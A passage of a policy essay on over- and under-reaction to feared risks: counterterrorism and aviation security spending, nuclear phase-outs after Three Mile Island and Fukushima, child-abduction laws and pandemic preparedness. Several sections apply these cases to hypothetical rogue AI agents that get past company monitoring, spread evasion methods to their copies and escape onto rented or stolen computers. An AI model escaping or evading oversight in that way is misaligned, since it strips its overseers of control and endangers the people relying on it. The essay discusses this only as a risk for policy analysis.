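The conclusion about ordinary terrorism is hard to overturn. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeated the calculation with effectiveness ranging from 10% to 100%. Even if the new spending had removed the whole risk by itself, it would have broken even only if there would otherwise have been 15 attacks a year on the scale of London. Giving extra weight to dreaded deaths also makes little difference. A study for the department suggested counting a death from terrorism as twice as bad as other deaths, but deaths make up only about $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from 2001, so doubling their value raises the total by a tenth.

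The case for the new spending is much stronger if it also reduces the risk of the largest attacks. If the country, with only the older measures, would have suffered ten $500 million bombings and one London-size attack every year, and a repeat of 2001 every decade, the expected loss would be $30 billion a year. These invented rates are far above anything seen since, yet the new spending would avert only $27 billion of that loss, about a third of what the spending costs. If there were also a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of the Grand Central bomb, and the spending removed 90% of that risk, the benefit would rise to $72 billion a year, nearly the cost of the programme.

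Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to manage a nuclear attack. They also argue that anyone who fears one should spend specifically on preventing it. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on guessing the probability of such an attack. Airport queues and concrete barriers do little to stop a bomb in a shipping container. If the spending removed only 10% of the nuclear risk, the total benefit in the example would fall to $32 billion.

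Officials should also be judged on what they knew at the time. In 2002, intelligence estimates put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, and Rudy Giuliani, New York's mayor during the attacks, later recalled that security experts had expected dozens more attacks. An official who believed this could reasonably have expected another attack on the scale of 2001 within two years, and at that rate the spending would have been justified. By 2005, after years of searching, the FBI had not found a single true al-Qaeda cell in the country. The estimated probability of another attack should have fallen sharply, and spending with it, but by 2009 the federal government was spending $50 billion a year more than before the attacks, well above the average increase for the decade. The case for over-response is therefore much stronger against the budgets of 2009 than against those of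 2002.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The same fear of hijacking produced both one of the best security measures of the period and one of the worst. Stewart and Mueller compared the two in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008). They assumed that without new precautions, hijackers would repeat the 2001 attacks once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. They credited intelligence, screening and other checks before boarding with removing half of that risk. They divided the other half equally among passengers and crew who fight back, hardened cockpit doors, and armed air marshals, about 16.7% each. But marshals flew on at most perhaps one flight in ten, so Stewart and Mueller reduced their share to 1.67%.

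Hardened doors cost about $40 million a year and, on these assumptions, save 50 lives, or $800,000 per life. Marshals cost about $900 million and save five, or $180 million per life. American regulators usually accept between $1 million and $10 million per life. The equal three-way split is a guess, but doors remain more cost-effective than marshals even if it changes greatly. The doors would stay under $10 million per life even if they removed only 1.33% of the risk. The marshals would cost $30 million per life even if no other measure on board or at the airport worked.

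Counting only lives leaves out most of the damage. When the full $200 billion loss is included, the doors return about $83 for every dollar spent and the marshals about 37 cents, so the conclusion still holds. The 2008 estimate left out a danger that the doors created. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

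Passenger resistance, probably the most effective of the three, costs nothing. Before 2001, crews had orders to cooperate with hijackers, because most hijackings ended in negotiation. Once people knew that a hijacker might intend to crash the plane, they stopped cooperating. In December 2001, passengers and crew overpowered the "shoe bomber" on a flight to Miami.

The air marshal programme continued despite being poor value. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, put its cost at $1.06 billion in 2016 and found that it again failed a cost-benefit test, this time as a defence against bombs. Police task forces and sniffer dogs passed. In the paper's model, reducing the share of flights with marshals from 20% to 5% lowers the chance of stopping a bombing from 93.1% to 93.0%.

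### Extra deaths on the roads

Some of the harm came from travelers' own choices. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks because they drove instead of flying. A nonstop flight carried about the same risk of death as a 12-mile drive, so replacing a long flight with a long drive greatly increased a traveler's risk.

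Air travel fell by 20% in October 2001 compared with a year earlier, and by 12% in December. Before the attacks, road traffic had been growing by 0.9% a year. Growth rose to 2.8% in the last three months of 2001, stayed near 3% until the following September, and then fell to 0.5%. The initial rise was largest on rural interstate highways (5.2%), which carry many of the long trips that might replace a flight.

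To estimate the additional road deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 as a baseline. He added nine crashes a month because the 2001 figures were slightly above average before September. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the next 12 months, by 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this amounts to 1,595 additional deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

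The timing fits the explanation well, but no record shows which drivers would otherwise have flown. In *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) re-examined the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths. They did find more deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal crashes involving an alcohol or drug citation, and suggested that stress was making people near the attacks drive worse.

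One test of miles driven compared only nine monthly totals, so it could easily have missed a real increase. State figures show that in the three months after the attacks, Americans drove 27 more miles a month per person than a year before, compared with a usual rise of about 10. The increase was largest in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant, and deaths rose most where driving did. But deaths per mile also rose, by 4% across the country and 11% in the Northeast, so stress probably explains some of the extra deaths. Estimates for these three months range from no measurable national effect to about 1,000 deaths. Gigerenzer's estimate of extra deaths for the year is plausible, but attributing all of them to fear of flying goes too far.

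Airport security itself led more people to drive by making short flights slower. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this alone caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year. If that is right, the checks caused more deaths than a hijacking on the scale of 2001 every decade would have, which would average 300 a year.

Fear does not always push people towards a more dangerous alternative. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests that they did not switch to driving because Spain had less of a car culture than the United States, better public transport, and decades of experience with terrorism.

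### Whether the spending worked

No later attack in the United States came close to the scale of those in 2001. Defenders of the spending can argue that it prevented such attacks, and that Mueller and Stewart are therefore wrong to treat their absence as evidence against it.

The break-even calculation already allows for this, because it assumes that all the measures together remove 95% of the risk. The question is whether there were enough attacks to prevent. Between 2001 and 2013, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist extremists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and the attackers killed 19 people. If all 54 had succeeded and each had caused $500 million in damage, about as much as the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the total would have been $27 billion, equal to a little over four months of the extra spending.

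Mueller and Stewart argue against the possibility that the agencies foiled other plots in secret. The agencies usually publicised their successes, they say, and a *Washington Post* reporter who asked officials for examples of undisclosed plots, even in general terms, received none. Deterrence is harder to rule out, since someone who gives up the idea of an attack leaves no evidence of it. The low number of plots in the months after the attacks, before most of the new measures were in place, is evidence against it. The war in Afghanistan also drove al-Qaeda from its main base, and if that is why the threat shrank, domestic security contributed less to the decline.

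Some of the spending clearly passed a cost-benefit test. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year, and if it removed 90% of the risk, preventing one attack like those of 2001 every 60 years would justify it. The harm from a successful attack includes any excessive response it provokes, so the spending could also have been worthwhile if it had prevented another costly war, but the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

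### Why the measures lasted

Fear alone does not explain two decades of security spending, which kept growing as public fear declined. In simulations reported in *The Path Well Taken* (Burns, 2009), fear rises quickly after a terrorist attack and fades slowly. Burns also cites polls in which almost half of Americans in 2001, and 30% in 2003, strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights.

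One reason is that a politician who cuts a security measure gets no credit for the years without an attack and all the blame for the next one. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needs more of them. American airports made most passengers take off their shoes until July 2025, more than 23 years after the shoe bomber's attempted attack.

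New organisations also come to depend on the danger they were created to fight. By 2006 the Department of Homeland Security was the largest non-military bureaucracy in the federal government, and its employees' careers and scanner suppliers' contracts depended on continued spending. When Congress's auditors asked it to study the costs and benefits of scanning every US-bound shipping container, the department agreed that a study would be useful but said it would burden its resources. It is hard to measure how much staff and contractors added to the spending, because fear of blame would have produced the same reluctance to cut it.

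Officials may have overestimated the blame they would face for restraint. After a bombing killed 241 American troops in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan withdrew the rest and won re-election the next year. Britain faced a more serious domestic threat than the United States but spent proportionally less than half as much on security, and its politicians did not seem to suffer for it. These cases show that restraint can be politically safe, though neither involved reversing a precaution after an attack as deadly as the one in 2001.

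The most disruptive measure, the closure of American airspace to civilian flights, was also one of the shortest. Officials imposed it on the morning of the attacks, and airliners began flying again two days later. While flights were grounded, airlines were losing money and passengers were demanding to get home. Having to take off their shoes at airport security delayed millions of people by only a minute each time, so nobody had much reason to organise against it.

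### The warnings before the attacks

Before the attacks, the US government had done too little about al-Qaeda. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix urged headquarters to investigate whether the group was sending students to American flight schools. In its daily brief on 6 August, the CIA warned President George W. Bush that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, was determined to strike inside the United States. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask for either man to be put on a watchlist until late August 2001.

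Earlier attacks had also drawn limited responses. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, and President Bill Clinton ordered missile strikes. It bombed the warship USS *Cole* in 2000, and Clinton's administration did little that the public could notice. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, officials regarded terrorism as a high priority but did not turn that concern into basic precautions at home.

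Hindsight makes the right warnings look obvious, but a precaution can be cheap enough to justify without knowing which warning is right. On Stewart and Mueller's figures, hardened cockpit doors are worth their cost if an attack like that of 2001 would otherwise happen more than once in about 830 years. Doors might have achieved less before 2001, when crews were under orders to cooperate with hijackers, but even if they had been only a tenth as effective, they would have been worth their cost if such an attack were likely more than once in about 83 years. The government had not required this $40 million measure before the attacks, though it later spent $75 billion a year on security.

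After the attacks, officials went from overlooking leads to taking in too many. Senior policymakers received a daily spreadsheet of thousands of leads, called the "Threat Matrix". George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that believing even half of it could drive a person crazy.

### Similarities and differences with rogue agents

Terrorists adapt to defences, and a capable rogue agent might too. Stewart and Mueller modelled a terrorist who tricks an innocent traveller into carrying a bomb, which gets around intelligence, police work and no-fly lists. The chance of stopping the attack falls only from 93.1% to 88.6%, because the other layers still work, or to 91.2% if the trick also makes the bomb harder to set off. Their model treats the layers as independent, which is a riskier assumption for software because an agent that gets past one company's monitoring could pass the method to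 every copy of itself. Expensive fixed defences would then lose value quickly, and investigators who can move from one threat to another, as the FBI's can, would be a better use of the money.

AI incidents can also cause dread, as terrorist attacks do, and people may respond by switching to something more dangerous. A hospital that drops an AI system after a frightening incident may go back to a slower or less accurate method. Whether more people die as a result depends on the alternative, as it did in Madrid.

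But dread alone did not produce a large response to terrorism, in 2001 or afterwards. Terrorism frightened Americans throughout the 1990s without leading to security budgets anything like the later ones, and there was no great demand for new measures after a gunman murdered 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. The large response to the 11 September attacks followed thousands of deaths on live television. A rogue agent that steals data or disrupts a company for a day may get a reaction much closer to the muted one after the bombing of the USS *Cole* in 2000.

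Al-Qaeda was also a foreign enemy, and no American industry made money from it or lobbied to keep it operating, whereas a rogue agent would probably run on a domestic company's model and use computers that other businesses need. Airlines lost heavily from the fear of flying, so they had good reason to support measures that reassured passengers. An AI company, by contrast, might welcome monitoring rules that restore trust but resist an order to switch off its main product. The experience after 2001 therefore gives more reason to expect years of excessive spending on monitoring, inspections and new agencies than long shutdowns.

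Whether such spending would be excessive depends on the worst case. The $75 billion a year that looks wasteful against bombings would break even against a $100 trillion catastrophe that would otherwise happen once in 1,200 years, if it removed 90% of the risk. If it removed only 1%, it would break even only if the catastrophe would otherwise happen about once every 13 years.

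## Nuclear power and the fear of child abduction

The security spending that began in 2001 followed about 3,000 deaths, but fear can also shape policy for decades after far smaller losses. Germany closed all its nuclear power stations, although no accident at any of them had killed a member of the public. Strangers abduct very few children, yet the United States passed a series of laws against child kidnappers.

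### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the newer of two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve pressure and stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

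Very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Even someone at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what people there absorb from natural sources in a year. Several investigations found negligible health effects. Still, about 140,000 people fled the area.

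Much of the official response dealt with what had gone wrong. The NRC required better operator training, better instruments and more reliable valves, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and made companies rehearse emergencies several times a year. The NRC says these changes greatly improved safety. The agency is judging its own work, but the stuck valve and the misleading instruments were real faults that other plants could have shared. Keeping the undamaged reactor next door shut for six years is harder to defend. According to Physics Today, that reactor restarted in 1985 and later supplied more than 800,000 homes.

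### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities did not order another reactor for about three decades. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* gives the common explanation that the accident turned the country against nuclear power and many new NRC rules raised costs sharply.

The American nuclear industry was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident, which weakens this explanation. Hultman and Koomey (2013) pointed out in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

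In a blog post on whether the accident caused the industry's troubles, Koomey puts more weight on weak demand and high interest rates. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, enough to double demand in a decade, and utilities ordered power stations expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3% a year, which adds only a third in a decade. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for a plant that took ten years to build and earned nothing until it opened.

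Defenders of nuclear power reply that fear made the plants expensive. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. The number of NRC guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New rules often applied to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out and redo finished work. The changes required after Three Mile Island added an estimated 10% to labour costs and 15% to material costs.

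Those figures support the claim that regulation raised costs, but they also imply that most of the increase came before the accident. There is better evidence that the accident slowed construction. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) found that the amount of steel and concrete installed per hour of work dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. It also attributed about 30% of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, between 1976 and 2017 to safety rules and inspections that directly interrupted work. Much of the rest came from a new design with thicker steel and from ordinary mismanagement, such as crews left idle without tools.

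Public opposition may have raised costs in other ways. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Many leading environmentalists of the time preferred coal. The paper's finding is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if local protests and lawsuits delayed construction.

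Evidence from other countries is mixed. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that rising costs were a policy choice, because several countries avoided them. Koomey replies that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had an accident like Three Mile Island. South Korea is the best example of falling costs, but its figures come from the utility and nobody has audited them independently.

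Stricter regulation also doesn't prove that the fear was excessive. Early designers had underestimated earthquakes and tornadoes, and engineers had thought a meltdown almost impossible until one happened after relatively few years of reactor operation. Some of the new rules were needed to make the plants as safe as their builders had said they were. The accident probably hastened a decline that had already begun and made it harder to reverse, so it is weaker evidence of over-response than is often assumed.

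### Germany after Fukushima

Germany's reaction to the Fukushima disaster is much stronger evidence. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 250,000 Germans joined anti-nuclear protests over the following weeks. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, and by the end of May it had decided to close all 17 of the country's reactors by 2022.

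The tsunami did not make Germany's reactors more dangerous. But a previous government had already negotiated a phase-out by about 2022, after years of protest and the fallout that reached Germany from Chernobyl in 1986. Merkel's government had only recently postponed the last closures into the 2030s, so Fukushima brought them forward by about ten years.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the first ten reactor closures. They trained an algorithm on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power stations, then used it to predict how much each station would generate with and without the closures. Between 2011 and 2017, the closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and imports and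 natural gas replaced most of the rest.

Burning more coal put more soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into the air. Jarvis and colleagues combined the extra emissions with earlier research on air pollution and health, and estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

| Effect of the closures | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
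| Damage to the climate | $1.8 billion |
| Higher cost of generating and importing electricity | $1.6 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −$0.2 billion |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | $12.2 billion |

The total depends heavily on how many deaths the pollution caused and the value placed on each life. Jarvis and colleagues valued a life at $7.9 million. At $3 million, the total falls to $6.4 billion. When they used readings from air-quality monitors instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths halved to $4.3 billion. In the version published two years later, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

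The closures still fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the cost, as Mueller and Stewart did for terrorism. At $12 billion a year, the policy costs about $250 billion over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. The highest estimates of the cost of Fukushima are about $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even only if, without them, Germany had a one-in-three chance of an accident that costly. Even at the lowest published estimate of the policy's cost, the required chance is about one in ten.

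The real chance was far lower. One cited estimate gives a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If German reactors were about as safe as average, the chance of an accident in Germany over the 21 years was at most about 1%.

A German voter might answer that a nuclear disaster is worse than its financial cost because it would make land uninhabitable and expose people to a danger they had never accepted. That preference is reasonable, but it would have to be extremely strong. If the odds of an accident were 1%, the voter would have to consider it as bad as losing $25 trillion, several times Germany's annual economic output. The voter would also have to care much less about the people killed by coal smoke, who had not accepted that risk either.

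Yet in a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people could easily picture a nuclear accident but could not see the deaths from coal, since no doctor can trace a particular death to a particular power station. The closures raised wholesale electricity prices by only about 4%, so few households would have noticed.

The owners of the reactors opposed the closures, but they had less reason to fight them because they also owned coal plants. The closures raised operating profits by 17% at plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, and by 64% at plants burning hard coal.

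### Cold homes in Japan

Japan shut down all its reactors over the 14 months after the accident. Power companies replaced the reactors' output with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) could compare changes in electricity use and deaths across cities. Where the increase was larger, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

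Neidell and colleagues attributed about 1,280 deaths in 21 large Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the national total was about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere. For the accident itself, the researchers counted about 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

Their comparison may understate the harm done by the response. The evacuation was also a response to the accident, so by their figures almost all the deaths came from efforts to avoid radiation. But without an evacuation more people would have been exposed, and in the first days officials did not know how much radiation the reactors would release. The initial evacuation was easier to justify than keeping people away for years.

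Fukushima exposed a real weakness in how Japan protected its reactors from tsunamis, and shutting them down temporarily for inspections was sensible. But by late 2013 every reactor in the country was off again, and none restarted until August 2015. Some plants were on coasts with a much lower risk of a large tsunami, and each additional winter of high electricity prices caused more deaths.

### What kept the fear going and what weakened it

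Some people had an interest in keeping the public afraid. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that after Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians, and members of Congress who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions started speaking against nuclear power much more often, but did not speak more often about other threats to public safety.

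These results can't explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, because the last order came eight years before Chernobyl. They do help explain why the industry failed to recover. Makarin and colleagues also found that democracies that stopped building reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that those reactors were more likely to have accidents.

Direct experience and local news mattered too. The wind carried fallout from Chernobyl over Sweden, where rain left much more of it in some places than in others. In *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, Mehic (2023) found that people in the more contaminated areas became more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear power grew mainly among those who followed local media closely.

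Public opinion has since moved back towards nuclear power. In Gallup's polls, American support fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016 but had recovered to 61% by 2025. Germany kept its last three reactors open for an extra winter after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. When they closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought closing them was the wrong decision. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and Japan's government dropped its goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible.

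Even Three Mile Island is due to reopen. Its surviving reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, mostly due to cheap natural gas. In 2024 its owner agreed to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft. National Review's *The Real Three Mile Island Disaster Was Shutting It Down* (2024) welcomed the deal as a retreat from a misguided war on nuclear power.

These reversals suggest that Germans and Americans changed their minds when the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power became visible. Coal smoke had been killing Germans every year since the closures began without changing opinion much, but high energy bills and the threat of shortages changed it within months.

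### Fifty thousand kidnapped children

Six-year-old Etan Patz disappeared on his way to a school bus in New York in May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island. In 1981 Adam Walsh, also six, was abducted and murdered after he became separated from his mother in a Florida department store. Adam's parents campaigned for a national response, and tens of millions of people watched a 1983 television film about the case. Dairies began printing photographs of missing children on milk cartons.

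Campaigners and politicians often claimed that strangers abducted 50,000 American children a year, and said that about 1.5 million went missing. Joel Best, a sociologist, showed in *Threatened Children* (1990) how such numbers misled people. A campaigner would describe a murder and then give the total for all missing children, most of whom were runaways who soon came home. Listeners assumed the total referred to cases like the murder.

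In 1985 the *Denver Post* reported that the FBI had handled only 67 kidnappings of children by strangers in the previous year. That figure was too low, because local police handled many cases without the FBI. The Justice Department then paid for national surveys of "stereotypical kidnappings", in which a stranger or slight acquaintance holds a child overnight, takes the child at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep the child or kills the child. The first survey estimated 200 to 300 cases in 1988. Later surveys estimated 115 in the late 1990s and 105 in 2011, or about one for every 700,000 children.

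A broader legal definition covers any case in which someone outside the family moves or detains a child by force, even for an hour. By that definition there were about 58,000 abductions in 1999, but most were by people the child knew, and few resembled the cases on television. Relatives, usually parents in custody disputes, took about 204,000 children that year.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) helps explain how a rare crime came to seem common. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In an availability cascade, each person who expresses a fear makes it easier for others to think of the danger, so more people become afraid and talk about it.

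Kuran and Sunstein describe two processes that drive a cascade. Some people adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it, and assume somebody has checked it. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Both probably happened with missing children. Few parents could check a national statistic themselves, and a politician who questioned it risked seeming heartless to grieving families. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or feed a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may be sincere, as Adam Walsh's parents surely were.

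A cascade can also spread a true belief and draw attention to a danger that officials have ignored, so the theory explains how an alarm grows but not whether it is justified. The counts show that the alarm over child abduction was greatly exaggerated, but correcting the numbers did not end it. Congress passed its best-known laws on the subject in the mid-1990s, about ten years after the *Denver Post*'s articles.

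### Alerts and public registers

One response to the fear was the AMBER Alert, named after Amber Hagerman, a nine-year-old who was kidnapped and murdered in Texas in 1996. When police believe a child is in serious danger, they send a description of the child, the suspect and any vehicle to broadcasters, road signs and, since 2013, mobile phones. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which Congress helped establish in 1984, credits the alerts with recovering more than 1,200 children.

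The criminologist Timothy Griffin and colleagues examined 448 AMBER Alert cases in *Does AMBER Alert "Save Lives"?* (2016). The alert helped recover the child in just over a quarter of them. But these children resembled those who came home without the help of an alert, and many were with a parent who probably did not intend to hurt them. Murderers usually act too fast for an alert to stop them. A study for Washington State's attorney general found that about three-quarters of abducted children who were murdered died within three hours.

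A better argument for the alerts is that they are cheap. If a programme costs $5 million a year, and regulators value a life at $10 million, it needs to save only one child every two years to justify its cost. Griffin's sample can't rule out an effect that small. The share of stereotypical kidnappings in which the child came home alive rose from 57% in 1997 to 92% in 2011. The alerts may have contributed, but mobile phones and surveillance cameras, which also help police find people, spread over the same period.

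Registers of sex offenders have had larger effects, both good and bad. In 1994 Congress told states to keep registers of people convicted of certain sexual offences and crimes against children. That summer a neighbour in New Jersey with previous convictions for sexual offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. Her parents said they would have protected her if they had known about his convictions. In 1996 Congress passed Megan's Law, which required states to tell the public about dangerous offenders. The House of Representatives approved it by 418 votes to none.

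In *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (2011), J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff separated the effects of registration (giving offenders' names to the police) from those of notification (giving them to the public). They used crime reports from 15 states, which had introduced the two policies at different times. A register of average size reduced reported sexual offences by about 13%. Almost all of the reduction was in crimes against people the offender knew, such as relatives and neighbours, and there was little evidence that registration protected strangers.

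Notification seemed to discourage people who were not on a register from committing a first offence, presumably because they feared public exposure. But it made people already on a register more likely to reoffend. Prescott and Rockoff suggest that people who have lost their jobs, homes and friends have less to lose from another conviction. The increase in reoffending is the opposite of what Congress intended, and the harm grows with the number of people on the register.

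Other evaluations are less favourable. In *Megan's Law* (2008), Kristen Zgoba and colleagues found no effect on reoffending in New Jersey, where the law cost the counties they surveyed almost $4 million in 2007. Even a perfect register would miss most offenders. In *Does a Watched Pot Boil?* (2008), Jeffrey Sandler and colleagues studied 21 years of arrests in New York and found that about 95% of people arrested for registrable sexual offences had no previous conviction for one.

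Most of these measures targeted strangers, who pose less danger to children than people they know. In a Justice Department analysis of sexual assaults reported to the police, Howard Snyder (2000) found that strangers committed 7% of those against children, relatives 34% and acquaintances 59%. Reducing assaults by relatives and acquaintances would have meant training teachers to notice abuse, supervising adults who work with children, and investigating families, churches and sports clubs. Those institutions could oppose such measures, while no one lobbied on behalf of kidnappers.

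Some criminologists call such laws "crime control theater". They are symbolic measures whose main purpose is to show that somebody is doing something, and they can be a misdirected response even when they cost the government little. Parents who taught their children to fear strangers may have felt they had dealt with the problem, when the greater danger was someone the child knew, such as a coach or an uncle. Symbolic measures may do the most harm by leading people to stop demanding better ones.

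### How governments might treat AI agents

Fear of nuclear power led governments to restrict an industry, while fear of child abduction led them to create alerts and registers. A government can order a reactor to shut down because it knows where the reactor is and who owns it. It can't do the same with an unknown kidnapper, so politicians looked for other measures. Parents were at least as afraid of kidnappers as of reactors, so the strength of the fear does not explain the different responses.

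Like nuclear reactors, the large data centres where a few companies train the most capable AI models are easy for officials to find. But a rogue agent that has escaped onto rented or stolen computers may be hard to find, like a kidnapper. Officials who can't find it may act against the companies they can find, as Germany's government acted against its own reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Closing a data centre would be misdirected if the agent was no longer running there.

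Daily use of AI makes a general shutdown less likely. Germany could switch off eight reactors at once because it had coal plants and could import electricity. A company might replace one chatbot with another just as quickly, but a hospital that has redesigned its work around AI may have nothing to fall back on. If people feared AI in general, there would be no rival product to switch to. Governments would probably find it easier to restrict models and data centres that do not exist yet, because nobody depends on them.

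Such restrictions could be wise if new models were much more dangerous than old ones. But they could also keep businesses using old models even when new ones were easier to control, similar to the effect Makarin and colleagues found with old reactors. To avoid this, the rules would need to allow safer replacements.

Where governments don't want to disrupt services, symbolic measures are more likely. A law might require every chatbot to have an off switch, or create a public list of dangerous models, without requiring anyone to check which agents hold powerful credentials inside companies. Those agents are the equivalent of the uncle or the coach, because a business has already let them in. Prescott and Rockoff's results suggest that confidential reports to a regulator could do more good than public lists, although an AI company that fears for its reputation may respond to publicity quite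 differently from a person with a criminal record.

The German case also weakens the premise that the harm containment causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents. For over a decade, Germans could easily imagine the accident they were preventing but hardly noticed the deaths from coal smoke. A cloud shutdown would meet immediate pressure to end it, but the harm from a ban on new models would be hard to see, like that of the phase-out, because it would consist of things like undiscovered medicines and safer systems that were never built. If fear of rogue agents leads to a lasting over-response, a ban of this kind is more likely than a shutdown.

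## Feared threats that met weak or late responses

Fear alone is not enough to produce strong action. Fear of terrorists, nuclear accidents and kidnappers produced responses that lasted for decades. Pandemics, climate change and malicious software have also frightened many people, but governments and companies responded late, spent too little or stopped too soon.

### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

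Experts expected a pandemic long before 2020. Britain's government put pandemic influenza at the top of its first public register of national risks in 2008. The US Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million to prepare for emergencies in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. By 2020 the annual grant had fallen to $675 million, and inflation had reduced its value further. Federal money to prepare hospitals fell by almost half over a similar period. Swine flu, Ebola and Zika each brought a burst of emergency money, but annual funding continued to decline.

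The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) concluded in *COVID-19* that public and private institutions failed to protect people. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019, but the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January 2020. Many governments then waited to see how far the virus would spread. The panel called February "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*.

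Britain's official Covid inquiry reached a similar verdict in November 2025. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the inquiry believed voluntary distancing and isolation before 16 March 2020 might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Ministers ordered one on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling which suggested that acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 (RNZ, 2025).

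A rough calculation supports the inquiry. British officials usually value preventing a death at about £2 million, so preventing 23,000 deaths would be worth £46 billion. National output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its February level, a loss of roughly £10 billion a week, so an earlier lockdown would have been worth an extra week of closure. Many of the people who died were old. If each lost ten years of life, valued at £60,000 a year, the benefit falls to about £14 billion, which is still more than the cost. This calculation leaves out missed schooling and long-term illness.

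In mid-March the government's scientific advisers thought cases were doubling every five or six days, when the true figure was nearer three. Even at the slower rate, a week's delay would more than double the number of infections, so officials had reason to act sooner based on what they knew at the time.

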